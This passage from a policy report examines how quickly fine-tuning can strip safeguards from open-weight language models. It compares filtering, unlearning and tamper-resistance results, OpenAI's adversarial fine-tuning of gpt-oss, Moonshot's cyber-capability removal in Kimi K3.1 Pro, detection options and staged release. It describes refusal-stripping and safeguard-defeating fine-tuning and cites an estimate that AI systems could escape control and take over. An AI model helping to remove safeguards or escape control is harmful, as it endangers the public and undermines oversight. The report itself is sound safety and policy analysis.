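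But the computing used for pre-training rose even faster. As a share of pre-training computing, DETER's resistance fell unevenly from about 0.017 per cent in the smallest model to 0.010 per cent in the largest. An adversary would need more computing to restore the capability in a larger model, but a smaller share of what the developer used to pre-train it. Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler form of DETER on the largest model to protect its general abilities, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

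Rathi and Radford found the same decline in relative terms. For every safeguard they tested, recovery took a smaller share of pre-training compute in larger models. The share fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

Results from protein models are more encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences that excluded viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the excluded proteins. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover the missing capability. The paper also says, citing Rathi and Radford among others, that strict filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more fine-tuning to undo than safeguards added after pre-training. That overstates the evidence from language models, because Rathi and Radford's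 best result was 13-fold and their result for filtering whole documents was only 1.5-fold.

None of the filtering experiments used a language model with more than 7 billion weights. Leading open-weight models are many times larger. The trend depends on both the safeguard and the unit of measurement, so extending it to these larger models would be guesswork.

The table below lists the main results. Steps and tokens from different rows are not directly comparable.

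| Safeguard | Weights in the model tested | Reported durability | Later tests and main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 8 billion | A handful of steps, in research cited by Tamirisa and colleagues | All 21 models in TamperBench failed |
| Unlearning (LLMU) | 8 billion | Under 20 steps, according to Tamirisa and colleagues | Measured by errors on text, for one attack |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 254 million | 50 steps, or 13 million tokens, according to Shilov and colleagues | Other unlearning methods have lasted up to several hundred steps |
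| TAR | 8 billion | Hundreds of steps; up to 5,000 in the preprint | Qi and colleagues defeated it with 1,000 steps |
| UNDO | 100 million | As durable as perfect filtering for 500 steps, according to Lee and colleagues | Testing stopped at 500 steps; weaker results on WMDP |
| SGTM | 254 million | 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, according to Shilov and colleagues | No more durable than strict filtering, but copes better with labelling errors |
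| Document filtering (biological threats) | 6.9 billion | At least 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, according to O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues removed much of the advantage |
| Document filtering (medicine) | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens, according to Glarou and Jaggi | Threshold based on predicting text |
| Token filtering (medicine) | 1.8 billion | 13 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, according to Rathi and Radford | 0.23 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's tests of a smaller model |
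| DETER (medicine) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens, according to Glarou and Jaggi | Published in November 2026; tested only on medicine |

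## Do developers and governments measure this before weights are released?

Developers and governments usually test an open-weight model without fine-tuning it first. In 2025, before publishing a model's weights, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an adversary might, but it measured how capable the model could become, not how long that would take. Nobody appears to have published a breakout time for any leading open-weight model.

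### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Özcan and colleagues report that the company had delayed the release, citing safety concerns. OpenAI described its tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers of earlier open models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these refusal rates describe only the published version, which an adversary can change.

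OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss as an adversary might. They trained it to stop refusing, which cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They also fine-tuned it to perform as well as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled adversary who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

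OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below that level too.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
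| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four in-house tests and worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | No comparison |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open models but would not advance it substantially. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss adds. But they also list reasons a real adversary might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, including their fairly small training sets and simple software tools.

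### A ceiling is not a time

The study estimated a ceiling, the highest level that a capable adversary could bring the model to. Breakout time is how soon the model would reach a given level. If even a well-funded attempt never reaches a dangerous level, the breakout time for that attempt is infinite and the developer doesn't need to count fine-tuning steps. If the attempt does reach that level, the ceiling doesn't show whether it took an hour or a month.

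Wallace and colleagues show one biology score rising above that of human experts during fine-tuning, but they do not estimate the time or cost of recovering the capability. They assumed an adversary with a million-dollar budget, which is not a recovery cost because a much cheaper attempt might have achieved nearly as much.

They also did not test how well a removal lasts. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction, so halving the text seems to have removed little of the model's biology ability. To test the filtering's durability, they would have had to train the model on the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own model.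 Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such training might have raised the ceiling further.

A ceiling can also go out of date. Better fine-tuning methods could raise it after a model's weights are public, when the developer can no longer respond. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and that safe releases would then probably need new approaches. They mention methods that prevent users from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks, which is tamper resistance. A developer could not use a low ceiling to justify releasing a model above the High level, and would have to rely on how long its safeguards last.

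### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot reduced a hazardous capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, and published the effect. According to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

According to the announcement, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in later training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

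Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, giving it three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |
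| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 per cent |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Without it, the extra training would have added 57.2 points to Kimi K3's score, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain. It also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but Maier notes that the capability did not fall to a low level.

The difference may be less certain than the decimal places make it look. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks of which the models solved 7, 17, 18 and 19, though a multiple of 21 tasks would also fit. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance.

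Moonshot's procedure also differs from the data filtering that lasted longest in the published experiments. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, so the models had little chance to learn the subject. Moonshot's removal, as Maier describes it, covered only the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro began as Kimi K3, so it would have kept much of what Kimi K3 learned about security in pre-training.

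Since the weights came out on 4 November, neither Moonshot nor anyone else appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot is unusually well placed to run one because it has already trained a version without the removal, which the test needs for comparison. It would need a larger set of tasks, though, because a gap of two tasks is too small to show when a model has recovered.

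Even a precise breakout time might not matter much in practice. Someone who wants help with an attack can already download a model that solved four-fifths of the tasks, so the time needed to regain the rest is a poor guide to when that person becomes dangerous. Breakout time is most informative when a removal makes a dangerous model harmless, which did not happen here by Moonshot's own figures.

### What governments tested on Kimi K3

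Two government bodies, UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, while it was available only on Moonshot's servers. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights came out. The report covers two tests, neither of which involved fine-tuning.

One was the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, on which Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models. It failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 on average.

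The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model, averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so a real company might well be harder to attack. But in OpenAI's tests a year earlier, which used different simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the attacks without hints.

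UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. They had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, but did not report needing to do so for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 therefore had no effective safeguard against cyberattacks, so there was no durability to measure. A fine-tuning test could still have shown how much capability an adversary might add, as OpenAI set out to learn about gpt-oss.

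AISI intended to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were public, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). It planned to use the method from its study of how many months open models lag behind closed ones. That method also compares models as their developers released them. By 26 October AISI had listed no further evaluation of Kimi K3 among its publications. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model, and its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. This finding is also evidence of what the model can do, but not of how fine-tuning changes its abilities.

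AISI knows how to run fine-tuning tests. It worked with O'Brien and colleagues on their filtering experiment, and in October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein models, finding filtering effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Both were research projects, and neither tested a leading language model that was about to be released. In August 2025 AISI wrote that it was not publicly known how developers evaluate safeguards for open-weight models or how well those safeguards work.

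Outside testers who want to fine-tune a model before its release need either a copy of the weights or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning for them. UK AISI and CAISI had neither for Kimi K3, as far as their assessment shows, and they say that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Time was also short, because Moonshot published the weights 11 days after opening access to the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, hundreds of times as many as the largest language model in the published filtering experiments. To test its resistance to fine-tuning in those 11 days, a government would have needed the computers, the data and Moonshot's agreement in advance.

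### What the rules ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to test models under fine-tuning. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

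Developers that sign the code must estimate the likelihood and severity of each serious risk and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website. They must consider that judgment when deciding whether to release the model in the EU. The code lists data filtering as one possible safeguard.

Under the code, developers should also make their safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, which it lists as an example, and consider how they will release the model. A developer of an open-weight model could hardly show that its safeguards are this robust without fine-tuning the model. Developers should also use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. This arguably already obliges them to search for the most damaging attack, as the better academic studies do.

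But the code sets no minimum number of fine-tuning steps, tokens or hours, so one developer could stop testing after 100 steps and another after 10,000, and both could call their safeguards robust enough. Developers also make the first judgement about which remaining risks are acceptable.

Other governments ask for less. In the United States, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests. Neither sets a minimum resistance to fine-tuning.

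China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The proposal could greatly affect Chinese developers if the authorities treated publishing weights as an export.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, so it doesn't recommend measuring breakout time before weights are released. It notes that a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some risk management practices into law, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute.

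Without a common standard, precautions depend on the company. Özcan and colleagues contrast two cases from 2025. Anthropic applied extra safeguards to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general tests, with few restrictions. The contrast shows that one company's caution had no effect on what another released, but it does not prove that R1 was the more dangerous model.

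Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. Government institutes would define the risk thresholds and test methods. They point to AISI's "safety case" as a format, a structured argument that links each claim about a model's safety to the evidence for it. A breakout time could be part of that evidence.

### Added risk or total risk?

Even if a developer had a reliable breakout time, people would disagree about how much it should count. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a model by the risk it adds to what people can already download or by its total risk.

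Some evaluations count only the risk a release adds, because a weak safeguard matters less when an adversary can get the same capability elsewhere. OpenAI emphasized added risk more for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do little once the weights are out. But being unable to correct a mistake could also be a reason to focus more on total risk.

Wallace and colleagues recognise the danger of looking only at the risk each release adds, because a series of open releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level even if no single release made much difference. If ten successive releases each raised the best open score on a test by three points, every developer could say that its own model added little, but the score would have risen by 30 points.

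The result also depends on which models count as already available. Moonshot says that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But an attacker may not be able to freely use a capability that only a closed model has.

The durability of Moonshot's removal matters more if K3.1 Pro is compared only with open models. By Moonshot's figures, the version without the removal scored above DeepSeek's open model, and the released version scored below it. If fine-tuning restored the removed capability, K3.1 Pro would again score above DeepSeek's model, and its release would have extended what open models can do. But on a test of 21 tasks, the released version would be only one task behind DeepSeek's model, a gap far too small to support a decision either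 way.

A sound comparison would use each model's score after fine-tuning, because an adversary would choose a model based on what it could do once fine-tuned. OpenAI used a fine-tuned score for its own model but not for the others, and Moonshot reported no fine-tuned scores.

### Weighing deaths against benefits

The 2025 blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and the author thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 implies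 an increase about three times as large. The author calls the estimate very uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually, and the author doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of openness are that large. The author still concludes that publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm. The author puts the chance that AI systems eventually escape human control and take over at roughly 30 per cent, and believes open weights reduce this risk by helping outside researchers study AI safety and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. Because the harms are severe and the benefits uncertain, the author would not campaign for such releases, but advises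 people who worry mainly about a takeover not to campaign against them.

Readers of the post questioned how it weighed the benefits and risks of releasing weights. One said that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and worked mostly with smaller ones, so a developer could withhold its largest model without hindering research much. The author agreed that this was uncertain but expected researchers to move to larger models. Another reader argued that open weights increase the danger from states such as North Korea, which might be unable to build a leading model but could fine-tune one. A third doubted that many terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, because they leave so many simpler methods unused.

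The author guesses that filtering out virology data, or unlearning it robustly, might make the risk two or three times lower, partly by making open models more annoying for terrorists to use. That would cut the expected deaths to between about 33,000 and 50,000 a year. A breakout time could help replace this guess with evidence, but only together with an estimate of how many people that much extra work would deter, because a safeguard that takes a day to undo might stop most amateurs or almost none.

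Skills used in cyberattacks can also benefit defenders. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot mentions old systems whose security gets little attention. The 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost on Moonshot's test may include skills that a defender would have used, and making the removal harder to undo also makes it harder for defenders to restore those skills.

### When a number reassures too much

A published figure can make a model look safer than it is. Headlines about K3.1 Pro said that Moonshot had curbed or cut the model's hacking ability. That was true relative to the version Moonshot did not release, but the hacking score was more than double that of Kimi K3, the strongest model Moonshot had released before.

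A breakout time could be misread in the same way, and developers would have reasons to encourage that. They choose the attack, the threshold and when to stop the experiment. TAR's designers later lowered their claim, which suggests that a first figure is likely to be too high even when researchers act in good faith. If a regulator set a minimum breakout time, developers might also design safeguards to withstand the official test and little else.

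However, the alternative to an imperfect figure is often no figure. Özcan and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot tell whether developers follow their own safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work, and note that Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its framework. Maier suggests asking other developers for the comparison Moonshot made between results with and without the removal. Even if Moonshot's test was small, it let readers see that most of the capability was still there, which they could not have learned from a general assurance about responsible training.

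Regulators could reduce the danger by giving short breakout times more weight than long ones, since a better attack can only shorten them. A short breakout time is good evidence that a developer should not rely on the safeguard when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model, while a long one is much weaker evidence that publishing the model is safe.

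## Could anyone detect a restored capability in time to respond?

A breakout estimate is most useful to a government when breakout would take longer than detecting it and responding. This is unlikely for a released model. Private fine-tuning leaves outsiders almost nothing to observe, and the longest run by O'Brien and colleagues took only about 17 hours, so even an immediate warning would leave little time. The most dependable response, strengthening likely targets, can take months or years.

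### What private fine-tuning leaves to observe

Inspectors in Iran could look for large plants and a rare material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Enforcement still required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

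Fine-tuning needs the public model file, some training text and a suitable computer. As The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains, people who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer. The site that supplied the file may have recorded the download, but a download for a harmful purpose looks the same as any other.

Someone who rents a computer, shares the restored model or orders materials for a weapon is easier to observe. Cloud providers, hosting sites and suppliers might each notice at a different stage.

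### Cloud providers

Companies that rent out computing have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). This data can show how much computing a customer used, but not whether the training text was about contract law or pathogens.

The oversight proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* is also aimed at training on the scale of the leading models, but fine-tuning can be far smaller. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the 17-hour run took roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 1/800 of the 10²² operations at which monitoring would begin under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement.

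*The Closing Window* (2026) states that a computing threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and any model someone can train below the threshold stays harmless. Fine-tuning a published model can break the second condition, because the developer has already done most of the computing.

Governments could lower the threshold, but it would then cover a lot of ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for typical academic and business projects. The computing used for one biomedical experiment would be enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

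Identity checks would be less intrusive, but knowing a customer's name would not reveal a restored capability. It would mainly help investigators trace someone they already suspected. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The rule had not taken effect when AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarised a copy from March 2025. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly.

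### Sites that host models

A hosting site can find a restored model only if someone uploads it, and by then the fine-tuning is over. People do upload altered models in large numbers. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped of their ability to refuse, up from about 600 in 2024 (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). In July it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer, 2026).

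These counts show how openly altered models circulate, but not how many are dangerous. The tags concern refusals, not filtered-out knowledge, and a small model may never have had much hazardous knowledge.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards may not be designed for any of these purposes, so the policy does not clearly cover most of the tagged models. Hugging Face took down one model marketed explicitly for cyberattacks in early October 2026. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available, and the company did not respond when asked why it had treated them differently.

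Even with a stricter policy, the site would struggle to find models whose uploaders did not advertise what they had done. Casper and colleagues describe two techniques that might help. One compares the weights of two models to see whether they are related, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be uploaded each day. The other is a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model, but common changes such as fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable.

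Neither technique would show what a model can do, so the site would have to test for a restored capability. A proxy test gives only a rough indication of how dangerous the model is.

### Suppliers of physical goods

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who their customers are and whether an order contains a dangerous sequence. These checks cannot detect a restored model, but they may detect an attempt to act on its advice. They are equally useful if the advice came from a textbook or a colleague.

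On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that made such checks compulsory for part of the market. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal Science. Screening had been voluntary. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

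The policy does not cover researchers without federal funding, buyers in other countries or machines already in use. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI calls on Congress to close the gap for everyone outside federally funded science. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points out that foreign suppliers may also follow American rules because they want access to the American market.

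Supporters of screening do not expect it to be complete soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. The organisation wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some companies could still let a dangerous order through even if the industry met both goals, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep would-be attackers from finding out which ones.

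A cyberattack may need no physical goods, so there may be no supplier to raise the alarm, and the first outsider to notice might well be the target.

### What can anyone do once copies exist?

If someone finds a restored model on a public site, the site can take it down. That hinders casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, announced that it would ban models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised to archive the models before they disappeared, then uploaded them to another site. Civitai had given uploaders a short period of notice, so the announcement prompted people to make copies.

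The authorities can prosecute someone who uses a model in an attack if they can identify the person. The prospect of punishment may also deter others, but it will do less to deter people who expect to remain anonymous, live beyond the reach of the courts or are prepared to die in the attack.

Governments and companies can also harden the targets, for example by repairing software flaws or stockpiling protective equipment. They can do this without knowing who has the model, or even whether anyone has restored the capability, and the same measures protect against attackers who never used AI. But hardening is slow, so it would have to begin long before a restored copy appeared.

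Other governments could negotiate with Iran, impose sanctions on it or bomb its plants, but if they don't know who has copies of a model, they may have nobody to negotiate with and nothing to attack.

### Is the interval useful if nobody is watching?

If society can harden its defences without first detecting a restored capability, breakout time might still show how long it has to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner makes a closely related argument about the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

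Toner thinks that trying to block the spread of a given AI capability indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive. She compares it to trying to control uranium if bombs needed less and less of it. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would come under scrutiny, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. But she supports limited delays, which lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts, which let people start using that time sooner.

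Most of the buffer currently comes from the lag between closed and open models, which AISI put at four to seven months for cyberattack skills. A safeguard that took 17 hours to undo would add less than 1 per cent to a four-month lag, although finding data and recovering from failed attempts would take additional time. A safeguard that lasted six months would more than double a four-month buffer. Breakout time could therefore be useful for planning only if safeguards lasted far longer than the published experiments suggest.

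To be safe, planners would also need to estimate the shortest time the safeguard was likely to hold, and finish preparing within it. They would know when the interval began, because the release of a model is public, but not when it ended. A fine-tuning experiment that restores a capability gives only an upper limit on how long the safeguard holds. If a hospital system relied on a published figure of six months and somebody restored the capability in three, its defences could be three months late.

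### What the time would have to be spent on

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change an AI capability or limit its spread from measures that reduce the harm it does once it has spread. It calls the second kind adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where cutting emissions and building flood defences are separate tasks.

They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their simplest example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. To try to avoid an attempt, the company could make its staff's contact details harder to find. To defend against one, it could train staff to recognise such emails and restrict access to the files. As a remedy, it could keep some false documents among the real ones, which would make stolen files less useful.

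The table applies these categories to larger attacks. Its cyberattack examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and its biological examples come from Toner, who does not use these categories and stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert.

| Purpose | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | International justice agreements, better detection of intrusions | Screening of DNA orders and other key supplies |
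| Defend against the first harm | AI-assisted cyber defence, networks for sharing information | Stockpiles of protective equipment, a universal flu vaccine |
| Remedy the damage | Backup systems, rapid repair, compensation | Disease monitoring, rapid production of vaccines and treatments |

Some of this work would take longer than a buffer of a few months. The new American policy on DNA screening will take about 11 months to phase in, and it is a single measure that covers only some buyers in one country. Much of the preparation would therefore have to begin before a leading model had the capability, which requires forecasting what to prepare for. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, offers nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen.

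In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect software flaws found with the help of AI, verify and rank them, and pass them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that it had started to receive and rank findings, but that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. Nobody has measured how long defenders generally take to turn access to a model into working protection, so nobody can tell whether a six-month buffer is long enough.

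Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, there might be no warning. Özcan and colleagues see the present as a "narrow window" in which societies can still prepare while the threats are comparatively limited, but they insist that preparation should reinforce AI governance rather than replace it.

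### Staged release

A developer can also create time to prepare by releasing a model in stages. It might first give access to a small group, then let the public use the model on its own servers, and publish the weights last. Until then, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards or cancel the release.

One possible release stage, especially relevant to breakout time, is to let people fine-tune the model on the developer's servers before they can download it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to prepare for a release would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it would be trying to learn how people might misuse the published weights. The developer could observe attempts to restore a capability while it could still withdraw the model. But anyone who expected the weights to come out soon could wait, so seeing no attempts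 would be weak evidence that nobody intended to try.

Developers seldom report using staged release. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 open-weight models, including the most downloaded language models of 2025, and found no mention of staged release. Commey compares five well-known releases. OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Three later models, including gpt-oss, came out the day they were announced, and Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its announcement. Commey chose these cases to illustrate different approaches, so they do not show how common each one is.

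Commey also analyses a version in which selected defenders receive the model before everyone else. The head start is useful only if they put protection in place before the public release, and before adversaries obtain an equivalent model some other way. Commey assumes that defenders finish at an average rate μ and adversaries succeed at an average rate λ, both constant over time. If the head start lasts for time τ, the probability that the defenders finish first is

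P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's baseline, adversaries need just over a year on average (λ = 0.95 per year). If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2 per year), a head start of 11 days would give them about a 6 per cent chance of finishing in time, and 264 days would give them about a 60 per cent chance. Even if the developer never published the weights, the chance would be only 68 per cent, because adversaries might get an equivalent model first. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a delay of a few days achieves little unless the defenders are almost ready when it begins.

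Defenders also need a model that will help them. Hugging Face's response team turned to an open-weight model after the 2026 attack because closed models' safeguards had blocked requests that contained real attack commands. If a developer gave defenders early access through a similarly restricted service, their head start could run out without helping them much.

Commey recommends tying a release that favours defenders to concrete milestones, such as tested software repairs and protected systems, and reviewing the plan if defenders do not implement the promised protection.

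## What happens to the measure when fine-tuning is cheap and repeatable?

A breakout estimate for Iran describes a single programme for which failure would be a severe setback, whereas many people can attempt fine-tuning, most of them can fail and lose little, and one success may give everyone the capability. This difference is the most serious objection to borrowing the nuclear measure, because it affects which number is worth measuring.

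### One success is enough

A state enriching uranium has a limited number of centrifuges and a limited stockpile, both hard to replace, and the uranium in one weapon cannot also go into another. If a breakout attempt fails, the state may not get a second chance, because it may lose its plants to an air strike and will have shown other governments what it intended.

A failed fine-tuning run costs the rent on some processors and leaves the original model file unharmed, so a person can start again from the same point for as long as the money lasts. They can also run several attempts at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs $200 and has a 5 per cent chance of success. The first success would take 20 attempts on average and cost $4,000. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success would require 59 attempts, at a cost of $11,800. If the person rented enough machines to run all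 59 at once, they would take no longer than a single run.

Because spending more can shorten breakout time in this way, an estimate in days is not very informative unless it comes with a budget. Recovery cost, meaning the money, computing and data needed to reach the recovery threshold, is a more stable measure.

The example assumes that attempts fail independently. If they all fail for the same reason, for instance because the training text lacks an essential fact, 59 attempts will do no better than one. The person also has to recognise which attempt worked. In biology, that could mean judging answers that only an expert can check, or trusting a proxy test.

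Copying makes the difference from enrichment larger still. Nobody can duplicate enriched uranium, but someone who has restored a capability can duplicate the model for the price of storing a file. If the $11,800 search succeeded and 1,000 people ended up with the result, it would have cost less than $12 per person, and 999 of them would have needed no skill at fine-tuning. Altered copies of gpt-oss alone, with the refusals stripped out, already number in the hundreds, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

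### The cheapest attempt among many

A model's recovery time is the time taken by the fastest successful attack. Similarly, when many people try to restore the capability, the recovery cost is that of the cheapest successful attempt, which can be far lower than the cost of a typical one.

In an invented example, restoring a capability would cost each of 100 people between $1,000 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. The typical cost is about $50,000, but the lowest of the 100 averages about $2,000. With 1,000 people, the lowest averages about $1,100, because a larger group has more chances to include someone who finds a cheap way, though its members are no more skilled.

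An average over a laboratory's own runs is therefore the wrong figure to publish. Glarou and Jaggi come closer by reporting the successful settings that required the least fine-tuning, though they searched a limited range and other people will try settings outside it.

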